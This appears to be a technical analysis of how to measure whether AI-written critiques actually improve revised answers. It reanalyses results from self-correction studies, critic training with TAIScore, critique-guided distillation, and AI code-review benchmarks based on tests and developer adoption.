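Half the drafts are correct, so a critic that changes nothing scores 50%. In cross-critique, where a model critiques someone else's solutions, GPT-4o scores about 5 points above that baseline and o1-mini about 16. But GPT-4o would have done better on average by ignoring the drafts and answering the questions itself, scoring 58.6% rather than 55.1%.

Suppose a model with GPT-4o's direct accuracy kept the half of the drafts that were right and solved the other problems from scratch. If those problems were no harder than the rest, it would finish at about 50 + 0.5 × 58.6 = 79%. They probably are harder, since other models had failed on them, but the gap between 79% and GPT-4o's 55% is large. GPT-4o must have broken many right drafts, left many wrong ones unrepaired, or both.

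O1-mini beats its direct accuracy by 6.3 points, but some of its direct scores look too low. On College Math it scored 20.1%, against 41.6% for GPT-4o. Yet on one set of problems in *UGMathBench* (2025), another test of undergraduate mathematics, o1-mini was slightly ahead, with 93.5% against 91.9%. In the second run of RealCritic, o1-mini received only wrong drafts and still finished with 34.8% right on College Math and 74.9% on ARC, higher than its direct scores of 20.1% and 68.1%. A wrong draft is unlikely to help, so something probably went wrong when the model answered directly.

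The cause may be formatting. One direct answer shown in the RealCritic paper lacks the box that usually marks the final result in mathematics tests, and a grading program can miss an unmarked answer. If that happened often, correction scores would include credit for presenting an answer that the model already had.

As a rough check, suppose o1-mini's direct score were 41.6% on College Math, matching GPT-4o's, and 87.5% on ARC, the score it reached after self-critique. If the average weights all eight tasks equally, o1-mini's average direct accuracy would rise from 59.3% to about 64.4%, and its advantage from cross-critique would shrink from 6.3 points to about one. Its self-critique gains on the two tasks would also largely disappear. O1-mini would still be well ahead of GPT-4o in the closed loop, but much of that lead would come from its ability to solve problems.

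The same doubt applies to a more recent result in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which reports that Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after a second pass. Both scores are far below what this model normally achieves on grade-school arithmetic. The first pass may have cut answers short or formatted them in a way the grader could not read. A large gain from an unusually low first score is a reason to inspect the first answers before crediting the revision.

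### Newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer hard reasoning questions, criticise their own answers and then revise them. The paper gives each kind of change as a share of all questions. Dividing by the number of answers that were wrong or right at the start gives the fix and break rates for the open-ended questions:

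| Model | Right before | Fix rate | Break rate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 17.0% | 15% | 24% | 25.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% | 24% | 25% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9% | 9% | under 1% | 82.3% |

All five models gained, unlike most of the conventional models in RealCritic. DeepSeek gained more than twice as much as Gemini Flash Lite, even though its fix rate was slightly lower, because it broke far fewer right answers. Because 83% of Mistral's first answers were wrong, it gained almost nine points even though it broke right answers at a higher rate than it fixed wrong ones.

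On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after revision, even though 77% of its initially correct answers became wrong. With initial accuracy at 11%, many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and revision replaced them with other guesses. A modest net gain on such a test is weak evidence that the critiques found real errors.

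None of these runs includes a second attempt without a critique, so the raw gains include any effect of simply trying again. Zhang's larger study suggests that gains are not automatic. Asking a model to reconsider its answer without new evidence lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of open-weight models and tasks. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a neutral prompt lost the least accuracy, and stronger prompts to switch answers added more harm than good. A closed-loop score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the critic and the reviser.

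Many models find it harder to identify faults than to repair them. *RefineBench* (2025) has 1,000 problems in 11 fields and grades each answer with a checklist. Most models improved little over five rounds when they had to find the faults themselves, but improved significantly when they received feedback. Without the checklist, they struggled to tell which of the checklist's points their answers still needed to address. This comparison isolates the value of a good critique better than RealCritic's self-critique mode, since the reviser is the same either way. However, the supplied feedback may draw on the same checklist that is later used to grade the answer.

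Reasoning models complicate the measurement further, because they check and revise candidate answers before returning one. *AhaPro* (2026) looks for these revisions in a model's reasoning on Chinese picture puzzles. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of 203 wrong first candidates and changed 4 right ones to wrong ones. A critique written afterwards can get credit only for fixing the errors that remain. This may be why Gemini 3 Pro, which already had four-fifths of its answers right, gained so little.

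## Testing whether the critique caused the improvement

A corrected answer is weak evidence that the critique was good. In the counting problem, a strong reviser may reach the correct answer, 47, after being told only "This is wrong. Try again." A weak reviser may read the accurate critique but subtract 15 instead of 6 and get 38. An outcome score would then rank the vague critique above the accurate one.

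Patterns across many critiques can mislead in the same way. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) describes a critic for generated web pages. The average score of the revised pages rises from 38.5 for the shortest critiques to 54.0 for the longest. Longer critiques may have helped, but the critic may also write more about pages that are easier to repair. The paper calls the pattern descriptive rather than causal, because nobody assigned the lengths at random.

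### Uplift and its controls

Let *x* be the task, *y* the draft, *c* the critique, *R* the reviser and *S* the score. Uplift is then a difference between two expected scores:

*U* = E[*S*(*R*(*x*, *y*, *c*))] − E[*S*(*R*(*x*, *y*, ∅))]

Here ∅ means no critique, and E is the average over tasks, drafts, and the randomness in the critic and the reviser. The raw gain subtracts E[*S*(*y*)], the average score of the drafts, instead of the second term.

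People cannot unread a critique, but a model can start again from the same draft with no memory of it. An evaluator can therefore run both conditions on every draft. Replacing ∅ with something else tests a narrower claim:

| Control | What it has in common with the real revision | What the remaining difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Revision with no critique | The draft and a second pass | The whole effect of the critique |
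| Fresh attempts at equal budget | The amount of computation | Whether criticism is a better use of that computation than more tries |
| A generic message, such as "check your work" | The draft, a second pass and a prompt to look for errors | The value of a specific diagnosis |
| A specific critique of another problem | The length, tone and level of detail | The value of a critique that fits the draft |

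Fresh attempts are a weak control by themselves because they come from the same model as the draft and, on average, score no better than it did. They are a strong control only when a method such as a test suite or a majority vote can pick out the best one. RealCritic's baseline, the accuracy of a model that answers directly, is a fresh-attempt control.

Even a generic message such as "Your answer is wrong" gives the model a correct verdict if only wrong drafts receive it. A critique written for another problem may make the revision worse, and comparing the real critique with it would then exaggerate the benefit. It is therefore safest to compare the real critique with whichever control did best.

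### Larger critics and larger revisers

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, studied writing tasks, which have no answer key. On 1,000 tasks from a benchmark called WritingBench, they replaced either the critic or the reviser with a larger model and kept everything else the same. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B rated the quality of each critique without seeing the revision, then rated how closely the revision followed the critique. The benchmark's own evaluator scored the drafts and the revisions. The table gives the average changes on a 10-point scale, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B):

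| What changed | Critique quality | Adherence to critique | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 8B → 32B, reviser Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, reviser Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, reviser Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, reviser Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, reviser Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
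| Reviser 4B → 32B (Qwen) | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Reviser 8B → 32B (Qwen) | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Reviser 3B → 70B (Llama) | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Reviser 8B → 70B (Llama) | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

A larger reviser added 0.39 points on average, and a larger critic added 0.09. Kim and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of a critique depends on the reviser.

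The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The judge rated the larger critics' critiques only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher, so a large extra gain was never likely. The comparison of revisers also lacks a condition with no critique, and a 32B model would probably improve a 4B model's story without any advice. The higher adherence shows that larger revisers follow critiques more closely, but we can't tell how much of their extra gain came from doing so.

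Some cases show how a higher-rated critique can be harder to use. One task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic's suggestions were to add a former rival, a link between calligraphy and freedom, and an ending that showed the effect on society. The reviser, also an 8B model, made most of these changes. The 32B critic's suggestions were to make the symbolism, motives, rival's story, climax, ending and dialogue work together. The same reviser added a few symbols but never connected the rival to the climax. The judge rated the 32B critique higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but adherence to it was much lower, 3.50 against 8.75. In another case, the 32B critique specified a love poem of 12 to 14 lines, but the revision grew to 17.

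Kim and colleagues chose these cases to show the mismatch, so the cases don't indicate how common it is. Lower adherence also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain. With the Qwen3-8B reviser, the larger critic lowered average adherence by 0.22 points, but the gain rose by 0.09. Following half of an ambitious critique may improve the work as much as following all of a modest one.

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on five tasks: planning meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles, speeding up programs and filling in a missing sentence of a story. Varying the critic from 0.6B to 32B parameters changed the success rate at speeding up programs by at most 4 percentage points, while varying the reviser over the same sizes changed it by 50. For meeting planning, the range was 9 points for the critic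 and 32 for the reviser. Here too, the critics differed less than their sizes suggest. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques contained nothing misleading, compared with 70% of the largest critic's.

A weak reviser can make a draft worse even when the critique is sound. When a 32B model wrote both the draft and the critique, revision left the result worse than the original draft in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser made a draft worse and the 32B reviser did better with the same draft and critique. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, and the small reviser had changed parts of the draft that were already correct. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored. Judging the critic by the small reviser's results would have counted all 50 cases against it.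 The proportion may not hold for failures in general, because the cases were limited to those where the larger reviser succeeded.

### TAIScore

Kim and colleagues propose a score that tries to judge cause and effect directly. For TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, a judge model reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It rates four things from 1 to 10:

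- **Critique quality:** whether the critique is true to the draft, specific, important and actionable.
- **Uptake:** whether the revision follows the critique.
- **Targeted gain:** whether the revision is better on the issue that the critique raised.
- **Faithfulness to the prompt:** whether the critique and revision keep to the original task.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this score serves as the reward for training a critic. The four ratings guide the judge's reasoning, but no formula connects them to the score. The instructions call for a low score if the critique is generic or if the revision improved for unrelated reasons. A critique such as "This is wrong. Try again." should therefore score badly even if the reviser then reaches 47.

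TAIScore needs only one revision per critique, whereas uplift needs a second run for comparison. But TAIScore's judge isn't shown what the reviser would have done without the critique, so a critique that points out the double count would score highly even if the reviser would have noticed it anyway.

The choice of judge seems to matter only moderately. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts, and agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that both judges ranked without a tie. The judges' top choices overlapped on 89.5% of prompts, but ties inflate this figure, because if one judge gave all four revisions the same score, its top choices would always include the other judge's.

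To compare rewards, Kim and colleagues trained three copies of an 8B critic. One received TAIScore. Another received an outcome-only reward from a judge that compared the draft with the revision and never saw the critique. The last received a critique-only reward, the average of six ratings of the critique's text. The same untrained 8B reviser then used each critic's feedback on the same drafts, which scored 72.33 on average. Subtracting the gain without a critique gives the uplift:

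| Feedback | Raw gain | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| TAIScore critic's critique of another draft | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| 8B critic, critique-only reward | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| 8B critic, outcome-only reward | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore reward | 2.78 | 1.81 |

The control shows that about two-thirds of the raw gain with the 120B critic would have come without any critique. The TAIScore critic's raw gain is not quite twice that of the much larger 120B critic, but its uplift is three and a half times as large. The generic critique added almost nothing and the mismatched one did harm, so the TAIScore critic's advantage must come from what it writes about the particular draft.

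It is less clear why TAIScore beat the outcome-only reward. Kim and colleagues argue that an outcome-only reward credits critiques for improvements they did not cause. But during training, the critic writes four critiques of each draft, the same reviser uses all four, and the critic learns from how each critique's reward compares with the group's average. The improvement the reviser would have made without a critique is on average the same for all four, so it largely cancels out.

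A simpler explanation is that the outcome-only reward is coarse. It gives 1 for a better revision, 0.5 for a similar one and 0 for a worse one. If all four revisions beat the draft, all four critiques get a 1 and the critic learns nothing. TAIScore, with ten values, can still rank them. Testing an outcome-only reward on a ten-point scale would show how much of TAIScore's advantage comes from its finer scale.

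Kim and colleagues also trained the 8B reviser to prefer its revised texts to its drafts, so that it would write better without a critique. Here the three rewards gave much closer results. The model's score rose from 72.33 to 75.18 with the critique-only critic, 75.63 with the outcome-only critic and 75.96 with the TAIScore critic. Training used only revisions that a judge preferred to the draft, which probably hid some of the difference between critics. When they retrained the critic as the reviser improved, the score rose to 76.72.

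On 50 prompts, human raters preferred the model trained with the TAIScore critic 35 times and the one trained with the 120B critic 7 times, with 7 ties. They did not compare TAIScore with the other two rewards, so only automatic scores support its lead over those.

### Using a critic with another reviser

If usefulness depends on the reviser, a critic trained with one reviser may suit another less well. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different reviser, and used all three to train Qwen3-8B:

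| Reviser during the critic's training | Gain of Qwen3-8B | Its final score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | +3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 | 74.62 |

Much of the benefit carries over to a different reviser, but both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained 120B critic, which brought the same model to 75.41. A developer who plans to change revisers might do better with a large general-purpose critic than with a small one trained with a different reviser.

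The experiment cannot show whether a critic does better because it was trained with the reviser it is tested with or because it was trained with a stronger reviser. Qwen3-8B is the largest of the three revisers, and a critic may learn more from a reviser that can carry out its advice. Testing all three critics with Llama-3.2-3B would help distinguish these explanations. If matching matters, the critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B should perform best.

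### Second attempts with and without a critic

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, compared guided and unguided second attempts by an AI agent. Their method, ECHO, trains the agent and its critic together. Two of their test settings are WebShop, a simulated online store, and SciWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. At three stages of training, the agent attempted each task once. It then made eight more attempts with critiques and eight without. The gains are the average reward of each set of eight minus the reward of the first attempt:

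| Setting and stage | Without critiques | With critiques | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, early | +0.81 | +6.54 | +5.73 |
| WebShop, middle | +0.59 | +5.42 | +4.83 |
| WebShop, late | +0.23 | +7.54 | +7.31 |
| SciWorld, early | +0.32 | +2.82 | +2.50 |
| SciWorld, middle | +0.43 | +3.65 | +3.22 |
| SciWorld, late | +0.34 | +3.78 | +3.44 |

The unguided gains are close to zero, as expected when the control is an average of fresh attempts. Using the best of the eight unguided attempts instead would have been a harder test, but it would require a way to identify the best one.

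The critiques clearly helped, but the critic's own insight may not be the reason. The critic sees the official score and details of how the task was marked, which the unguided agent doesn't see, so the critiques may have helped by passing on that information. ECHO also updates the agent only on attempts made with a critique in the prompt, so the agent may have come to rely on having one there. Giving it a critique from another task would test for this reliance.

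Some evidence suggests that the critique's content mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether the second attempt fixed the issue the critique had raised. Excluding unclear cases, the second attempt fixed it about 75% of the time early in training and 90% to 95% of the time later.

Yang and colleagues used a stricter control, in which the reviser sees the draft but gets no critique. Compared with this control, critiques from their smallest critic, the 0.6B model, raised accuracy by 10.3 points in meeting planning, 7.9 on the logic puzzles and 5.2 in news summaries, and raised success at speeding up programs by 11.1 points. These figures are averages over revisers of different sizes, and averages over drafters of different sizes were similar.

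These are large effects for such a small critic, especially on the logic puzzles, where about a third of its sampled critiques were misleading. Even a flawed critique may direct the reviser to the right part of the draft, or any text in place of a critique may make the reviser work harder. The study didn't test generic or mismatched critiques, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Specific, generic and mismatched critiques

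Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, varied the content of the critique while keeping everything else fixed. Their method trains a student model on a problem, the student's own answer, a teacher model's critique and the teacher's improved answer. In tests, the student sees only the problem, so any benefit must come from what it learned during training.

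For this experiment they made three versions of a training set of about 10,000 problems. The student's answers and the teacher's improved answers were identical in all three. One version had the real critiques, and another had critiques of unrelated problems. The third repeated a single message: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." The table shows average accuracy over three training runs:

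| Critiques in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 85.5% | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Generic | 85.7% | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Specific to another problem | 85.6% | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the critiques' content made no difference, because the student already scored 85.3% before training. Relevant critiques had a small advantage on MATH-500 and a larger one on the two sets of competition problems. Critiques of other problems were worse than the generic message on all three harder tests, and on AMC23 they left the student below its original score of 22.5%.

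The competition sets are small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so relevant critiques beat generic ones by just four correct answers across three runs. Mismatched critiques lowered scores on AMC23 by much more than the variation between runs, which is the strongest evidence here that the student used the content of the critiques.

In a separate comparison, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed the critiques entirely and reported a relative drop of up to 114% on AMC23. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means that the score with critiques was 2.14 times the score without them. If so, since the method scored 37.5% on that test, the version without critiques would have scored 17.5%.

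*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes solutions and learns from a stronger teacher's token-by-token scores. The teacher tends to follow the student's mistakes. On problems it could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% when it started fresh to 29% when it continued from late in a wrong solution. Yet about three-quarters of the errors it pointed out were real.

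The paper's method, CriticOPD, uses this ability. The teacher lists the errors in a wrong solution, and the student rewrites everything after the last one with the list and the correct answer in view. The teacher scores the rewrite with the same feedback in view, but the student learns from it without the feedback. The researchers then changed the feedback and measured the student's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, using one training run for each version:

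| Feedback during the rewrite | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.57% | |
| Critique only | 53.72% | −0.85 |
| Generic message only | 53.11% | −1.46 |
| Correct answer only | 48.67% | −5.90 |
| Ordinary distillation, with no rewrite | 50.18% | −4.39 |

Removing the critique lowered the score by 5.90 points, but this version still gave the student the correct answer, and it scored 1.5 points below ordinary distillation. The paper's likely explanation is that the student learned to state answers without the reasoning that leads to them. Most of the 5.90-point loss therefore seems to reflect the harm of an unexplained answer rather than the value of a critique.

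The generic message was "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." It beat ordinary distillation by 2.9 points, two-thirds of the full method's gain. Even random rewards have improved some models, so a training gain alone is weak evidence that a critique helped. The fairest test of the critique's specific content is to compare a critique that omits the answer with the generic message. That critique leads by only 0.61 points, barely more than the variation of about half a point between training runs.

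In a further comparison over three runs, the full feedback scored 1.78 points higher than the generic message, but the full feedback includes the answer. The ranking also reversed when the length limit, above which solutions counted as wrong, was about 16,000 tokens instead of 32,000. The generic message then scored slightly higher, at 50.86% against 50.32%.

Even so, 0.61 points probably understates the teacher's contribution. Students given the generic message also restarted right after the last error the teacher had found, so they benefited from its diagnosis. They received the message only when their solution was wrong or unfinished, so receiving it revealed that the solution had a problem. A version that restarted students at a random point would show how much the location alone was worth.

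## Code review scored by tests and by what developers change

Programs are easier to check than most other work because an evaluator can run tests on the revised version. Code review also leaves a public record. On the hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, reviewers comment on it, and anyone can see what the developer revised before merging the change into the main program.

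### Turning review comments into tests

Zhang and colleagues, who supplied the keyboard-check example, built a benchmark called c-CRAB in March 2026 by turning human review comments into tests. They began with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. **Filtering.** Two of the researchers labelled 100 comments by whether each raised a specific problem that a test could check. They then adjusted a prompt until GPT-5.2 could pick out such comments reliably, and had it sort the rest. This removed questions, thanks and praise, and left 595 comments.
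2. **Writing tests.** GPT-5.2 wrote a test for each comment, using the code before and after the problem was fixed. The test had to fail on the old code and pass on the new. GPT-5.2 had up to three attempts, and 481 comments ended up with a valid test.
3. **Trial repair.** A coding agent, Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6, revised the old code from the human comment without seeing the test. The researchers kept the comment only if the test then passed. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests.

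To score a review tool, they gave its comments to the same coding agent, let it revise the code and ran the tests. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reviewer | Comments written | All tests passed (of 234) | Behavioural tests passed (of 42) | Structural tests passed (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 75 (32.1%) | 16 | 59 |
| Devin | 1,344 | 58 (24.8%) | 13 | 45 |
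| PR-Agent | 524 | 54 (23.1%) | 16 | 38 |
| Codex | 324 | 47 (20.1%) | 16 | 31 |
| Human reviewers | 234 | 234 (100%) | 42 | 192 |

At least one of the four tools passed 97 of the tests, or 41.5%.

### What the pass rates measure

Human reviewers score 100% because the researchers removed every comment that the coding agent could not turn into a passing revision in the trial repair. Without this step, the human comments would have scored 234 out of 481, or 49%. The step makes sense because it removes failures that have nothing to do with the tool under test. But it also shows that, more than half the time, a capable agent did not produce the expected result from a human comment that had led to a real fix.

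Behavioural tests run the code and check what it does, while structural tests, which make up 82% of the total, search the source text for particular names or patterns. For the database field limited to 200 characters, the test looks for TextField, the field type the human reviewer asked for. Claude Code's suggestion to raise the limit deserved to fail, but a revision that removed the limit in some other way would have failed too. Two of the researchers checked 50 benchmark items and found some tests that covered only part of the comment or were too closely tied to one implementation.

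Three of the four tools passed 16 behavioural tests and the fourth passed 13, so Claude Code's lead comes almost entirely from structural tests. Claude Code may have suggested changes closer to what the human reviewers wanted without finding more faults in how the programs behave.

Scoring by tests also doesn't penalize a tool for extra comments. Claude Code wrote about four times as many comments as Codex and passed 1.6 times as many tests. Per 100 comments, Codex passed 14.5 tests and Claude Code passed 5.6. Comment volume doesn't fully explain Claude Code's higher total, since Devin wrote as many comments and passed fewer tests.

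Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the agent revises the code without a review, which is the most important missing control. Every test fails on the original code, so they credit the review whenever a test passes after revision. But an agent told only to improve the code might pass some of the tests, especially those for unusual inputs, which programmers routinely check. The pass rates therefore don't measure how much the review improved the result. A long review may also lead the agent to rewrite more code and so pass more tests by chance.

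Despite the low pass rates, two annotators judged 77 of 92 comments from the tools (84%) useful. The tools raised robustness and testing more often than people did, and design, documentation and maintainability less often. Their pass rates on maintainability tests ranged from 7.9% to 27.0%. In one maintainability case, a human reviewer wanted a check written the way the rest of the project did it, which a reviewer could hardly infer from the change alone.

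The 84% comes from judging the text of the comments, and it is generous because a comment counted as useful if it named any valid issue or improvement, however small. The comments also came from only six pull requests. Still, the result supports the researchers' view that c-CRAB measures how many of the human reviewers' concerns a tool also raises, not how many faults it finds.

### Running the same tests before and after review

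In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) ran hidden tests on code written for 12 past GitHub issues, before and after an AI review. One model, either GPT-6.1-Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote the code and the other reviewed it. The first model then decided which comments to accept and could revise its work. Of the 40 runs that finished, four passed the tests both before and after the review and 36 failed both times, so the fix rate and the break rate were both zero.

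Reviews had little chance to help in this experiment. For nine of the issues, the models saw only the title, and none of those runs passed. Ten of the completed runs had a fuller description, but four of them had already passed before review, so a review had a realistic chance of repairing only six failures. The reviewer also could not run the code. The result is a reason not to assume that review helps, but the experiment is too small to show that it doesn't.

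*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a larger comparison on SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests. A second pass over the agent's solutions, without running any tests, fixed eight and broke two, raising the number that passed from 407 to 413. In a smaller experiment with 44 tasks, the agent had solved 33 before any review, 33 after a review that followed special checking procedures, and 32 after an ordinary review. Most of these solutions were already correct, so even a good reviewer had few failures to fix.

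### Counting the suggestions that developers act on

Tests also require someone to decide in advance what the code should do. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's response instead, counting a suggestion as useful only if the developer acts on it. By November 2026, the team had judged more than 500,000 pull requests with reviews from 18 tools, and it adds more every day.

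A small model, GPT-5 Nano, judges in three steps. It lists the tool's suggestions, lists the problems the developer fixed after the review, and matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that match a suggestion. For the 15 tools on the leaderboard, the median precision is 63.4% and the median recall is 35.5%.

More than half of the pull requests show no human activity after the tool's review, so the researchers apply filters. Each row adds a filter to those above it:

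| Pull requests kept | Share left |
|---|---|
| Merged, with a review by one of the tools | 100% |
| Not opened by a bot | 88.6% |
| At most 50 for each combination of author, project and tool | 83.8% |
| With a human comment or a commit after the review | 41.3% |
| Optional: from projects with several human contributors | 20.2% |
| Optional: with a human reviewer other than the author | 9.3% |

The tools rank similarly whichever filters apply, with rank correlations of at least 0.78. Average precision is about 60%, but the filters limit that figure to pull requests in which somebody responded. If unanswered pull requests counted as rejections of every suggestion in them, the average would fall below 30%.

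Teams also choose their tools, so a tool can look good because its users accept suggestions readily. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues adjusted for nine differences, including programming language and the size of the change. Devin's advantage in precision over the other tools shrank from 11.5 points to 4.6, and a small deficit for GitHub's Copilot became a small advantage, but the overall order changed little. One of the nine differences was the number of commits after the review. Adjusting for it could hide part of a tool's real effect, because a good review may itself cause more commits.

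### Agreement with experts

To test the judge, experts also matched 125 suggestions to developers' fixes. They were uncertain about 14 and agreed with the judge on 85.6% of the rest. This supports the matching step, but not the two lists the judge had drawn up beforehand.

A second check was whether developers act on good comments. Experts rated 150 comments from 11 tools, and the share of a tool's comments that identified real issues had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the tool's precision. This is encouraging, but the samples were small, at 6 to 32 comments per tool.

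The two measures are also less independent than they appear. The experts saw the complete pull request, including commits made after the review. They called 36 comments accurate and 80 partly accurate. The researchers counted 55 of the partly accurate comments as real issues because the expert had explained, for example, that later code had "already fixed" the problem. This correction is reasonable, since later commits can make a correct comment out of date. But it means that 55 of the 91 real issues were counted partly because the code had changed, which is close to what precision measures.

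The other comparison used 50 pull requests in which experts had labelled 136 issues. Across 11 tools, the rankings on the two benchmarks had these correlations:

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.53 |
| F1 | −0.05 |

With so few tools, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for precision runs from 0.12 to 0.94, and the correlation for recall could be due to chance.

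F1 shows no agreement even though precision and recall each show some, because a harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two numbers. In the developer data, recall is usually lower, since developers also fix many problems that the tool didn't raise, so F1 mostly follows recall. It mostly follows precision in the expert set, where precision is usually lower. Tools that comment sparingly tend to have high precision and low recall, which makes the two F1 rankings differ. F1 is the leaderboard's default summary, but someone choosing a tool would do better to look at precision and recall separately.

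The expert set is also imperfect. It omits 41 concerns that at least three unrelated tools raised, and many of those the researchers inspected were real bugs. All 20 tools missed the same six labelled issues, and at least three labels were wrong or debatable.

Changes in a single tool over time provide better evidence, since its users stay roughly the same. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues found eight sudden shifts in the tools' daily F1 scores, five of which coincided with updates the vendors had announced. They also had scores from the expert set before and after five of the shifts, and each time these moved in the same direction as the daily scores. The developer data therefore seem to show when a tool improves, though they do not settle which tool is best.

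### What acceptance and silence can mean

A developer may ignore a suggestion because they think it is wrong, already knew about the problem, planned to fix it in another pull request, considered it too minor, or never read the comment. CodeReviewBench gives all of these cases the same score.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 383 suggestions from AI reviewers that developers had discussed but not adopted. The most common reasons were:

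| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% |
| Someone applied a different fix | 24.0% |
| The suggestion was unnecessary or the code already handled the problem | 16.4% |
| Someone said the problem was fixed, but no matching change could be found | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another implementation or style | 10.2% |

Most of the rest were suggestions that developers had postponed. The suggested code was wrong in fewer than a third of the cases. In a quarter of the cases, developers used a different fix, which suggests that the critic had found a real problem. CodeReviewBench would probably give credit for many of those, because it matches concerns rather than exact code. However, all of these cases come from conversations in which somebody replied. About 85% of the reviews begun by AI agents ended after the agent's first comment, and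 nobody knows how common each reason for not replying was.

Acceptance is ambiguous too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research on people who trust AI suggestions too much, judge code by how plausible it looks or approve changes with little scrutiny. A developer may also make a change because a human reviewer raised the same point. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) therefore treats adoption and resolution rates as records of workflow events, which need further checks before they count as evidence of a repair.

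Acting on a comment can also have drawbacks. In Zhong and colleagues' data, adopted AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for human ones. AI suggestions also slightly increased a standard measure of code complexity, while human ones slightly reduced it. These differences are small and not necessarily bad, since adding a missing safety check increases both length and complexity. But they do show that adoption is a poor measure of the resulting code's quality.

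### How often do comments lead to changes?

Published rates at which developers act on AI review comments range from under 1% to over 70%, largely because researchers count different things. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied four early review tools on GitHub. They used a language model to check first whether each comment contained a specific suggestion, and then whether later changes at least partly addressed it. The model identified addressed comments with 91.5% accuracy on 150 comments that people had also labelled. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter test for suggestions that included replacement code. The developer had to change the same line, the new line had to be closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change had to survive into the merged program.

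Companies report their own figures. Trębacz and colleagues give the rate for OpenAI's code reviewer when used inside the company, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against written guidelines. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports on a review bot at the appliance maker Beko.

| Reviewer | What counts | Rate |
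|---|---|---|
| Four early AI tools on GitHub | Later changes address the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| People in the same projects | Later changes address the comment | 60.0% |
| AI agents in 300 open-source projects | Merged code moves towards the suggested code | 16.6% |
| People in those 300 projects | Merged code moves towards the suggested code | 56.5% |
| AutoCommenter at Google | Comment is resolved | About 40% |
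| OpenAI's reviewer | Author changes the code in response | 52.7% |
| Bot at Beko | Developer accepts and implements the comment | 73.8% |

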